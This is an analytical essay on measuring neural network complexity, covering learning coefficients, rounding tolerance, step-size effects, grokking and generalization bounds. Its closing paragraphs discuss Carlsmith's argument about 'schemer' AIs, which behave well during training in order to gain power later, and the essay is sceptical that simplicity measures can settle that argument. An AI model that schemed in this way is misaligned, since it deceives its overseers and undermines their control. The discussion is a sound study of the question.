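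An underfit network is a valid reference, but usually not the best one. The same argument applies to the two-weight model if we require a match on average instead of on every input. With the underfit network as the reference, the learner's excess error is at most 5.0 bits plus 0.153 bits per example. With the fitted network, it is at most 7.2 bits plus almost nothing per example, so the fitted network gives the tighter bound from the fifteenth example on. As with PAC-Bayes, the guarantee applies to the Bayesian learner, not to the checkpoint at w*. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C in practice.

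The link to program length is less secure. In an earlier essay, *Proof idea*, Bushnaq sketched an argument that Bayesian learning on transformers amounts to Solomonoff induction with limits on running time and memory. Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight. A specialist in singular learning theory replied that program length enters Solomonoff's theory through the prior. With continuous weights, the prior affects only a term that stays constant as data accumulate, while the learning coefficient multiplies log n. A relation between program length and the learning coefficient would therefore need its own proof.

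In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) construct, for every computable Bayesian model, a machine whose output probabilities match the model's up to a constant factor. The learning coefficient then appears as the coefficient of log n in an upper bound on code length. This result concerns the exponent for a whole model and does not cover the volume around a single checkpoint.

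*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) shows that, for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store weights at a fixed precision, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function matches the length of the function's shortest program, up to a logarithmic factor. But this holds only for the network with the smallest weights. Gaussian priors in particular call for caution, because in Musat's preliminary analysis the full distribution over functions that such a prior and the data produce seems unlikely to match the one based on program length. The 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M are therefore a length under one particular code, and can't be taken as the length of the shortest program that behaves like the model.

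## What the measures show on checkpoints from real training runs

Because the measures described so far are defined differently, agreement in how they rank the checkpoints of a real training run would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show why they agree. They might all respond to how much the network has learned, or to something the optimizer does during training, such as shrinking its step size.

### Learning coefficients and rounding on Pythia

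Urdshals and colleagues ran the main test of agreement. They estimated learning coefficients for *Pythia* models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and measured how coarsely they could round (quantize) the same weights. They used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed to become unstable.

Their method divides the range from −m to m into equal intervals, moves any weight outside the range to the nearer end, and rounds the rest to the nearest grid value. For each number of intervals, they search for the m that gives the rounded model the lowest loss. The critical number is the smallest number of intervals that raises the loss by at most 0.5 nats, so a less compressible model has a higher one. They chose 0.5 nats because the curves of loss against the number of intervals bend at about that point, and other tolerances gave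 similar results.

This tolerance is generous. In *Copying Before Suppression*, the loss of Pythia 160M fell by 1.06 nats between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so an increase of 0.5 nats would undo almost half of that progress.

The critical number and the estimated learning coefficient rose together during training. A straight line fits the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the fits cover only selected checkpoints, and leaving out the points where a curve bends raises R², so the result shows only that each curve has a long straight stretch. Step 90,000 is missing for the models with 14 million and 70 million weights because the rounding algorithm failed there.

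Urdshals and colleagues also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights. Factorization replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, and pruning removes whole attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens.

| Change to the weights | Relation to the estimated learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the best m | Straight line over selected checkpoints, R² of at least 0.98 |
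| Rounding, with m set to the largest weight | Compressibility falls as the estimate rises, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorization | Mostly the same direction, but flat late in training for the largest model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly the same direction |
| Noise of equal width on every weight | No simple pattern |
| Pruning attention heads, then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

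They suspect that equal-width noise gave no simple pattern because the size of the weights changes during training.

The size of the effect doesn't match the theory. Urdshals and colleagues derive a rule that, ignoring constants, a network with d weights and learning coefficient λ needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to stay within a tolerance of ε. At ε = 0.5, this is λ/d bits. Their estimates of λ are in the hundreds, and an estimate of 300 for a model with 160 million weights would give about 0.000002 bits per weight. Even a weight limited to two values takes one bit to store. The rule is also meant for small tolerances, so the experiment tests only the direction of the relationship, not its size.

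### Two rising curves will correlate

Training time increases from left to right along each of these curves. The estimated learning coefficient rises with the training step, smoothly in all but the three smallest models, and the critical number rises too. Any two quantities that both rise steadily will be strongly correlated, whatever they measure. For example, across nine checkpoints at steps from 10,000 to 90,000 in increments of 10,000, a straight line fits the square root of the step against its logarithm with an R² of 0.97. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical number against the training step gives much the same curves as plotting it against the learning coefficient.

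Comparing models of different sizes at the same training step would remove the effect of training time, but the estimates aren't suited to this because the sampler's step size was more than 300 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest. A better test would compare two runs of one architecture with different optimizer settings, using the same sampler settings for both.

The two measurements may also agree because both depend on curvature. Suppose that rounding to a grid with spacing Δ gives each weight an independent error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. These errors have a variance of Δ²/12, and the gradient cancels on average, so the loss rises by about

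½ · (Δ²/12) · tr(H) = Δ² · tr(H)/24,

where tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. In the quadratic approximation used earlier for the learning coefficient, the estimate at a minimum is half the sum of h/(h + α) over the curvatures h, with α = 10 at the settings used for *Pythia*. If nearly all the curvatures are far below 10, this is about tr(H)/20.

Both measurements would then depend mainly on the trace and would rise with it. The calculation is rough because a quadratic approximation is unreliable for an increase as large as 0.5 nats. But it could explain the agreement using only curvature, which Urdshals and colleagues consider less important to description length than redundancy among the weights.

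Complexity also appears to rise when it is measured by local volume. Scherlis and Belrose predicted that this volume would tend to shrink as a network learned, except possibly when the network consolidated its knowledge. During the training of Pythia 31M, they found that the volume dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly, at a rate they describe as approximately exponential. If the volume falls exponentially with the number of training steps, the complexity, which is the negative logarithm of the volume, rises linearly.

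Importance sampling made the volumes somewhat larger at every stage but did not change the trend. Part of the decline may be due to weights moving away from the centre of the initialization distribution.

Pythia 31M is one of the three small models whose estimated learning coefficient doesn't rise smoothly. The two measures therefore change in the same overall direction for this model but follow different paths.

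### Does rounding damage show how much a network has learned?

In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024) propose using compressibility to judge whether a network is underfit. They studied more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints of language models, but most of the analysis uses six *Pythia* models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. For each size, they took 20 checkpoints from the first 98,000 steps, about one pass through the training data, and rounded the weights to two, three and four bits.

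Their main method, GPTQ, uses sample text to keep the outputs of the rounded layers close to the originals. The models that had seen the fewest tokens for their size lost the least. With three bits per weight, the 12-billion-weight model showed almost no damage until it had trained on about 100 billion tokens, while the smaller models suffered earlier and more severely. The researchers fitted the formula

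increase in loss ≈ 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights outside the embedding layers, and P is the number of bits per weight. Doubling the training data therefore increases the damage by about 44%. Two other rounding methods gave similar trends.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that if a model's loss barely rises when its weights are rounded to a few bits, the model is probably undertrained, because it hasn't yet used the extra precision. They estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would need more than 17 trillion training tokens before four-bit rounding raised its loss by 0.2 nats. This test is easy to run and doesn't require the network to be at a minimum of the loss.

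They explain the result by how much the weights move during training. Early on, the weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the network has to work despite disturbances of that size. Later they barely move, and rounding pushes them outside the range they have recently covered. But the movement also depends on the step size, so smaller steps would narrow that range even if the network learned little more.

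### The effect of the step size

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues examined the step size using models from six open training projects and smaller models of their own. The developers of SmolLM3 kept its step size constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then reduced it. SmolLM3's error from four-bit rounding rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens. When the step size began to shrink, the error jumped by far more than it had at any earlier point.

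SmolLM3 alone can't show whether the step size or learning was responsible. Its validation loss followed roughly the opposite path, falling steeply at the start, slowly in the middle and steeply again at the end. Rounding error could therefore still measure learning, since the network may have learned most at the beginning and the end.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues got clearer evidence by training their own model with 160 million weights and starting to shrink the step size at several different points in training. Rounding error rose slightly while the step size was constant and jumped each time it was reduced. The error ended at similar levels in all the runs, although the longest run used 100 billion tokens, about ten times as many as the shortest. But when they used a cosine schedule, which lowers the step size gradually throughout training, they reproduced the earlier finding that rounding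 harms models more when they are trained on more data.

These results don't rule out that the model had already reached its capacity. Even 10 billion tokens is more than 60 tokens per weight for a model of this size, more than three times the common rule of 20. Rounding error might still have tracked learning much earlier in training. At 70 million weights, rounding error did rise with the amount of data after decay, but more slowly than under the cosine schedule.

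Other comparisons separate rounding error from loss more directly. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues varied the peak step size, rounding did less damage to models trained with larger steps, even at a similar validation loss. They found the same pattern with OLMo 2 7B after 300 billion tokens of training. The larger steps may have led to a simpler solution, as in Lau and colleagues' experiments with ResNet18. If so, rounding error doesn't measure the amount of learning that the loss reflects.

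Weight averaging lowers the loss without shrinking the step size. The researchers saved checkpoints every 500 steps from a run at constant step size and averaged the latest five. At full precision, the averages had a lower loss than the individual checkpoints but a higher one than the models from the decay runs. After three-bit rounding, the averages had a lower loss than all of those models. A lower loss therefore doesn't have to come with the reduced robustness to rounding that a decay causes.

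Later training can make a network more robust to rounding. SmolLM3 went through several further stages of training after the main run. Extending the length of text it could handle reduced the damage from three-bit rounding, while training on general reasoning increased it. The damage fell again after training on example answers and human preferences. The model presumably learned something at each stage, whether the damage rose or fell.

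Rounding error also depends on the earlier training history, not just the current step size. One cosine run had a much higher peak step size than a comparable run with a constant phase and a late decay, and it ended with lower loss and rounding error. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues caution that the step size may not cause the damage directly. They tested whether the rising gradient norm that Defazio described was responsible. An optimizer with his correction reduced the rise but left rounding error almost unchanged.

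All this weakens the claim that compressibility measures how much a network has learned. If one checkpoint needs more bits than another, we can't infer that it has learned more unless their step sizes changed in similar ways during training. As with sharpness, a run that stops before its decay phase could look simple mainly because its step size was still large.

The *Pythia* results may have the same problem. Cosine schedules were common in language models of that period. If Pythia's step size followed a cosine curve down to zero at its final step, 143,000, it would have fallen to about 30% of its peak by step 90,000. Rounding tolerance and estimated learning coefficients could then correlate with each other and with the training step partly because the step size was shrinking.

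### When complexity falls during training

In grokking, a network first fits its training data but does badly on new examples, then much later suddenly improves on them. Grokking is a useful test of complexity measures because the network may become simpler as training continues, and a measure that only increased with training time would not detect this.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after division by 53). The networks had one layer of 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input. Across 100 random seeds, the average learning coefficient, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell. Training accuracy was already near its maximum by then, and held-out accuracy rose sharply as the estimate fell.

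This is good evidence that the estimate can follow something other than training time, but a simpler measure, curvature, would have shown the same change. The trace of the Hessian, which Cullen and colleagues estimated with random vectors, followed the learning coefficient closely through the transition. The two measures diverged only after accuracy levelled off, when the trace rose while the learning coefficient kept falling towards a plateau. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network was then losing unnecessary directions while the remaining ones became sharper.

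The theory predicts the fall less clearly. It gives one approximate learning coefficient for memorizing networks whose hidden features stay fixed, and another for networks that have learned useful features. With p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give the following ranges.

| Solution | Formula | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, hidden features fixed | between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK | about 2,800 to 27,100 |
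| Generalizing, all hidden units in use | ½K(3p − 1) | about 80,900 |

On these figures, the generalizing solution is more complex than the memorizing one, the reverse of what the estimates suggest. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the first formula lets only the output weights vary. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a trained network may effectively use fewer than K hidden units, which would lower the second value. But the network would have to use fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 units for that value to fall below even the upper end of the memorizing range.

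The estimate's success on grokking is also limited evidence that it is reliable for networks that still underfit their training data. By the time the estimate peaks and falls, the training loss is already close to zero, so the weights are probably much nearer to a minimum of that loss than those of a language model partway through pretraining.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether the delay between memorizing and generalizing in grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy, which combines the loss with the learning coefficient. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. A line fitted to the results for those 168 had a negative slope but a low R², so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in delay.

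Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as consistent with the hypothesis. However, the formula as printed gives a positive slope if its temperature is positive, so it is doubtful that even the slope's sign supports the hypothesis. In a second experiment with 60 small networks of another kind, the sign of the slope depended on how he identified the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

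A simpler test in the same paper shows how the estimates can go wrong even after training has converged. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of increasing degree, for which the learning coefficient should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval around zero. High powers of small numbers are tiny, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and add little to the estimate. This is a more likely explanation than Lakkapragada's, which is that different polynomials give the same outputs on a limited interval, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. The highest degrees also exceed the number of training examples, 500, so the data can't determine some combinations of coefficients.

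### Learning coefficients as a marker of new circuits

Some researchers use changes in the estimated learning coefficient to detect new circuits, which are groups of weights that together perform an identifiable operation. One informal test tried this on a small network that has to compress several features into two dimensions. The expected event was a sudden rise from about 1.81 to 2 in the weight matrix's effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the matrix uses.

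Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed a clear jump in rank. In those runs, the estimated learning coefficient was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. Individual features had appeared much earlier, at around step 700, but the measurable change in the estimate came with the jump. At a different level of data sparsity, where no jump occurs, the estimate drifted about three times as much as at the standard setting.

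Drift in the estimate therefore didn't show that a circuit was forming, at least in this network. The test covers only one tiny architecture and hasn't been scrutinized as a formal study would be, so it can't establish what happens in language models. But it shows why a change in the estimate needs to be confirmed by another measurement, and why a single run is not enough.

### An experiment that would separate learning from step size

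To find out what affects the measures, researchers could compare a run at constant step size with branches that start from it at different points and decay the step size. At each checkpoint, they would compute the estimated learning coefficient, the local volume and the coarsest rounding that keeps the outputs nearly unchanged. The loss-curve code length would also be useful because it doesn't depend on curvature.

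The most informative comparison would be between checkpoints with equal loss. Decaying the step size early can bring a model to the same loss as training for much longer at a constant step size. If a measure mainly reflects what the network has learned about the data, the two models should usually have similar values. If the decayed model consistently looks more complex, the step size is probably affecting the measure. Equal loss doesn't guarantee that two networks have learned the same things, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several losses and with several random seeds.

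Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues carried out part of this experiment with their 160-million-weight model.

| Quantity | Constant step size | During decay |
|---|---|---|
| Error from four-bit rounding | rises slightly | jumps |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | rises early | jumps |
| Trace of the Hessian | stays roughly level | jumps |
| Learning coefficient | not measured | not measured |
| Local volume | not measured | not measured |

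If the learning coefficient estimated at α = 10 mostly reflects the trace, the rough calculation for *Pythia* implies that the estimate should stay roughly level while the step size is constant and jump when it begins to decay. A steady rise during the constant phase would instead suggest that the sampler detects a change in the network that does not show up in the trace.

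## Whether a guarantee about error says how complex the network is

Comparing checkpoints with equal loss could show what affects each measure, but not which one should count as a measure of complexity. On one view, a complexity measure must give a bound on the error on new data. Simplicity matters, on this view, because simple explanations tend to predict well, so a number with no consequences for prediction would be an arbitrary label. On another view, a complexity measure should describe what the network has learned, even if it gives no such bound. A network that has memorized a thousand random labels contains more information than an untrained one, although neither does better than guessing on new examples.

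### Priors trained on part of the data

The tight bound that María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached on MNIST relied on a prior trained on part of the data. PAC-Bayes theory allows this because the prior has to be independent only of the examples that enter the bound. We can split the training set in two, train on the first part and centre a prior P₁ on the resulting weights. The posterior Q may depend on all the data. If the second part has n₁ examples and r₁ is the error on them, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

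E_Q[R(w)] ≤ E_Q[r₁(w)] + √( (KL(Q ‖ P₁) + ln(2√n₁/δ)) / 2n₁ ).

In the invented example with 60,000 images, the fitted network had a KL divergence of 20,000 nats and a ceiling of 0.43. Suppose training on half the images brings the weights so close to their final values that the KL divergence from P₁ is only 50 nats. The penalty then falls to 0.03 and the ceiling to 0.05. The final network is the same in both calculations, but the 50 nats measure only what the second half of the images added.

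If training stops after the first half, we can set Q equal to P₁. The KL divergence is then zero for every network, and the bound becomes an ordinary test on held-out examples. Suppose we train a two-class network on 30,000 randomly labelled images until it has memorized them, and hold out another 30,000. The error on the held-out images is about 0.5, and the bound is about 0.51. The bound is almost exact and its complexity term is zero, although the weights contain thousands of memorized labels.

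The same construction applies to checkpoints. If a language model trains on each example only once, and the examples are independent of one another, then each checkpoint is independent of the later examples and can serve as a prior for them. In the two-weight model, with noise of width 0.1 and a prior of width 0.5 at the origin, the underfit network has a KL divergence of 2.42 nats and the fitted one 4.26. If we centre a prior of width 0.1 on a slightly earlier checkpoint of each, at (0.15, 0.15) and (0.65, 0.65), the values fall to 0.25 and 0.33. They now measure how far the weights have moved since the earlier checkpoint. To describe the whole network, we would have to add the nats needed to describe that checkpoint, which would restore most of the nats that the trained prior removed.

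In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) mention a related worry that researchers who optimize a bound for tightness may lose insight into why networks generalize. That may not matter to someone who only wants a certificate, but a held-out test usually provides a better one.

### A bound with the same penalty for every network

Than and Phan's bound for unmodified networks goes further, because its penalty depends only on the number of input regions, the number of training examples in each and the chosen confidence level, not on the network. They computed the bound for 30 ImageNet classifiers with 8 million to 645 million weights, using 200 regions. With randomly placed regions, the bound exceeds the training error by 36.651 percentage points for all 30 networks.

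| Network | Weights (millions) | Training error | Test error | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 133 | 18.5% | 30.1% | 55.1% |
| ResNet50, first version | 26 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% |
| RegNet Y 128GF, trained end to end | 645 | 5.6% | 11.8% | 42.2% |
| ViT L 16, first version | 304 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 40.1% |

The bound therefore ranks networks by training error alone. ViT L 16 has the lowest bound of the 30 networks, although its test error is well above RegNet's. Using other data to help choose the regions lowers most of the bounds by about ten points. Than and Phan acknowledge that when a network underfits, its training loss dominates the bound.

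Than and Phan also state their theorem too broadly. It covers any network, including one that depends on the training sample, but the proof fixes the trained network and then treats the training examples as fresh draws. This is correct for a network chosen in advance but not for one fitted to those examples. For example, a program that stores all the training images with their labels and gives a wrong answer for every other image has zero training error, so its ceiling would be 36.7%, but its error on new images is 100%. The test errors do all lie below the ceilings, but the theorem needs a further assumption to guarantee this.

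The lookup table shows why bounds on error contain complexity terms. If training can select any network, a low training error may result from the selection alone, so a valid bound needs a term that accounts for this. PAC-Bayes bounds use the KL divergence, and finite-code bounds use the code length. This supports the first view to some extent, since a guarantee from training data alone needs some limit on what training could have chosen. But the limit can come from a trained prior or from a fixed number of bits per weight, neither of which shows how complex a particular network is.

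Than and Phan also propose a quantity called Align, which weights the error in each region by the square root of that region's share of the data. Across six networks, Align had a correlation of 0.986 with test error, but they calculated it from errors on ImageNet's validation images. If all 200 regions held equal shares of the data, Align would equal √200 times the overall error on those images, so a high correlation is unsurprising and doesn't show that Align measures anything about the networks' weights.

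### How well complexity measures predict generalization

A measure might predict performance on new data even if nobody can prove a useful bound with it. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks (a standard design for images), systematically varying common training settings, and calculated more than 40 measures. They scored each measure with a version of Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it gets every pair wrong.

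*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* reports correlations of 0.360 and 0.398 for two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights, which means they ranked about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly. Removing the size of the weights from the formulas changed the correlations little, which is some evidence against the argument that sharpness needs to be combined with a complexity term.

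A measure that is right in nine experimental conditions out of ten and always wrong in the tenth still has a high average score, which can hide the consistent failure. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues therefore looked at the worst conditions (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They made 1,600,000 ranking evaluations of 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Every measure had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change, although some were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on SVHN alone.

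Zhang and Louis summarize *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Michael Gastpar and colleagues, as showing that no bound can be uniformly tight for overparameterized models, whose parameters the training data do not fully determine. Roughly, many underlying rules could have produced the same training set, and a given network does well under some of them and badly under others. Without assumptions about which rules are likely, no single formula can be close to the real error under all of them. The result does not rule out bounds that are tight on particular kinds of data, and a prior is one way to state the assumptions.

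#### Small changes in training, large changes in the measure

Zhang and Louis asked whether a measure stays the same when a change in training barely affects the network's performance. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and calculated the path norm. To get it, one multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root.

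| Optimizer and step size | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | near 0.1, with no steady direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error was similar in all three cases. The path norm also kept changing after the networks had classified every training image correctly. With a step size of 0.01, it slowly fell under stochastic gradient descent and rose under Adam.

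One PAC-Bayes measure was much less sensitive to these settings, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis also examined a compression bound that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. Its KL term barely changed as the amount of training data increased, and much of the bound came from the error that compression introduced. Stability alone isn't enough, since measures based on the parameter count were among the most stable.

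Defenders can reply that a good measure should depend on the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree when the function changes, but they object to measures that change while the predictions stay essentially fixed. They prove that, in networks with normalization layers, a particular schedule of growing step sizes makes the weights enormously larger while the network computes exactly the same function at every step. A complexity measure that depends on the raw size of the weights would therefore increase greatly.

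In Zhang and Louis's comparison, the best measure was the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. A PAC-Bayes bound based on this probability ranked the three data sets correctly and tracked the error as the training set grew. But the probability depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for any two checkpoints of a run and can't measure the complexity of either. Zhang and Louis estimate it with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks and can't capture how a network develops new features during training.

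#### Two measures instead of one

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* gives a more hopeful result by keeping sharpness and complexity separate instead of combining them in a formula. The researchers tested sixteen pairs of measures. Whenever one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, they checked whether it also had the smaller generalization gap (test loss minus training loss). The contradiction rate is the share of these comparisons in which it did not.

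For a ResNet18 classifier without normalization layers, pairing the size of the weights with the trace of the Hessian, adjusted for the size of each weight, gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%, about as bad as guessing. Replacing the trace with the rise in loss under noise half as large as each weight reduced the rate to 3.4%. For a WideResNet without normalization, however, no pair of measures had a rate below 27.7%. The method also ignores every comparison in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, so a low rate doesn't mean that the pair can rank all the networks.

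The function norm, which is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, performed best of the complexity measures when the researchers pooled different architectures. It doesn't depend on which weights represent the function, and it can be calculated at any checkpoint. In the two-weight model it is a constant times the absolute value of the slope. Leaving out that constant, it is 0.04 for the underfit network, 0.5 for the fitted one and 1 for the badly wrong slope of −1. A network that has hardly begun to learn may get a low value because its outputs are small.

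#### Why underfit networks need a different test

The researchers kept only networks whose training loss was already small, so their results don't cover underfit ones. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021), which looked for measures that work on individual layers, did test them at different stages of training. Zhang and Louis also followed their measures from the start of training, although they focused mainly on what happened after the network had fitted its data.

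The generalization gap is the wrong target for an underfit network, so adding early checkpoints to these tests would not be enough. An untrained network has an expected gap of zero, since its weights don't depend on the training examples. A measure that predicted the gap perfectly would rank an untrained network at least as favourably as any network that had started to overfit. Many language models see most of their data only once and may have almost no gap to predict at any checkpoint. Using the test loss as the target would avoid these problems, but then a measure could score well just by tracking how far training had gone.

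### Which functions an architecture favours

None of this counts against the second view, which doesn't require a measure to predict error. That view's difficulty is explaining why a given number describes complexity. Joar Skalse raises this problem in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A network with enough weights can fit its training data with many functions that would fail on new data, so something must lead training to the ones that succeed. For a Bayesian learner, this depends on the prior over weights and the map from weights to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any smooth map, so Skalse argues that they can't show that functions with a low learning coefficient are simple.

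Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials of degree up to four. Each of the five coefficients is a product of a different number of weights, from one to five. Given a single data point at (1, 1), the constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit perfectly. Skalse argues that the learner will favour x⁴, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged.

The exponent doesn't quite behave this way. As in the two-weight model, a product of weights adds 1/2 to λ whether or not its value is zero. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial, and only the multiplicity m differs. A smaller model makes Skalse's point without this complication. Suppose that there are two weights, a and b, and compare two ways of writing the same family of functions:

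| Model | λ when the truth is 1 | λ when the truth is x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| y = a³ + b·x⁴ | 1 | 2/3 |
| y = a + b³·x⁴ | 2/3 | 1 |

If a weight enters the model as a cube and has to be zero, the loss rises as the weight's sixth power, which adds only 1/6 to the learning coefficient λ. If the weight enters directly, the loss rises as its square, which adds 1/2. Both models can produce the same functions, yet the learning coefficient ranks the constant function as more complex in one and less complex in the other. The coefficient's invariance under changes of coordinates doesn't apply here, because the inverse of cubing is not smooth at zero.

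#### The replies

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, accepts much of this in his reply. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalize at all, but he says it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people care about.

Murfet does see a link to prediction error. For a Bayesian learner near one minimum, a standard result of the theory gives the expected error as

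L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the minimum and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit varies across the posterior. A lower λ therefore means a lower error when the other terms are equal. The formula narrows the second question to why networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. It applies to a learner that has already found the minimum, so it leaves out the extra loss from stopping early.

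Another participant in the discussion objects that the polynomial example is atypical, because it has the same kind of redundancy at every weight setting. In a network of ReLU units, simpler functions can create extra redundancy. If two neighbouring straight pieces of the function line up, the point where they meet can slide along the line without changing any output. A related argument concerns a learner with four hidden units and data from a network with three. The spare unit leaves many more ways to represent the true function, so the learner favours functions that a smaller network could compute. Skalse agrees that a low learning coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he maintains that this is a fact about neural networks that has to be added to the theory's general theorems.

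Skalse's own explanation combines the volume hypothesis with the claim that random weights produce a simple function exponentially more often than a complex one. One comment on his essay shows how much of this holds for any architecture. Let P(f) be the share of weight space that computes the function f, with weights stored at finite precision. We can identify f by describing the architecture and then narrowing down the weights, so

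shortest program for f ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + length of the architecture's description + a constant.

This is a version of a theorem by Leonid Levin. A function with a large volume must therefore have a short program, so it is simple in a sense that doesn't depend on the architecture, apart from the length of the architecture's description. The two-weight example with cubes fits this result, because 1 and x⁴ both have very short programs and the difference in their lengths falls within the constant.

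The inequality implies that a function with a large volume is simple, but a function with a small volume may be simple too, just as a file that compresses poorly may still have a short description. An architecture may give very little volume to some simple functions. The comment's example is repeated loops, which an ordinary feedforward network can't express easily. Polynomials satisfy the same inequality, so it can't explain why neural networks generalize better than polynomials do. That depends on which simple functions an architecture gives little volume to and whether those functions matter in practice.

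### Four claims about a network

The two views conflict less once we separate the claims that people make about networks, because each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| This network will do as well on similar data | Error on fresh examples, or a valid PAC-Bayes or finite-code bound |
| This network can be written in B bits | A code of that length that reproduces its outputs within a stated tolerance |
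| This checkpoint is simpler than that one | Code lengths or volumes for both, under the same code or prior and the same tolerance |
| Training chose this function because it is simple | How often training finds different functions, compared with how simple they are |

If the question is how well a network will perform on similar data, the total bound matters and the complexity term has no separate meaning. A trained prior is sensible for this purpose because it lowers the total bound.

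A claim that a network can be described in B bits requires no guarantee about its error. Zhou and colleagues' compressed networks would have been just as small if their error bounds had come out above 1. A low error on new data doesn't give a code length. An estimate of local volume can also support the claim, as long as it isn't too high.

Comparing two checkpoints is harder, because code lengths are only upper limits on complexity and show only which checkpoint is simpler for a given compressor. Performance on new data can't determine which is simpler, since the simpler checkpoint may have learned less. Estimated learning coefficients and rounding tolerance are also relevant, with the same reservations about step size as for *Pythia*.

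Measuring a single checkpoint cannot establish that training produced a function because it was simple. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a prominent argument that makes this kind of causal claim. Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. According to the argument, training favours simple models, and since a great many goals could motivate scheming, some of them will be simpler than the goal the developers intended.

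To support this, one would have to identify a kind of simplicity that training favours and show that the schemer has more of it. Volume under the initialization distribution is a natural candidate if training resembles random sampling. Pakman and colleagues found a considerable gap between training and random sampling when data were scarce, in networks that had all fitted their data. Singular learning theory requires a similar step, from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Murfet told Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that nobody has rigorously justified this step and that he treats it as a source of predictions to test.

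Even if training did resemble random sampling, current measurements would be far too coarse to show which of two goals is more likely. A 20-bit difference in complexity between two goals would make the simpler one about a million times more likely, but the estimated complexity of Pythia 31M exceeded the size of its stored weights at half precision by about 700 million bits.
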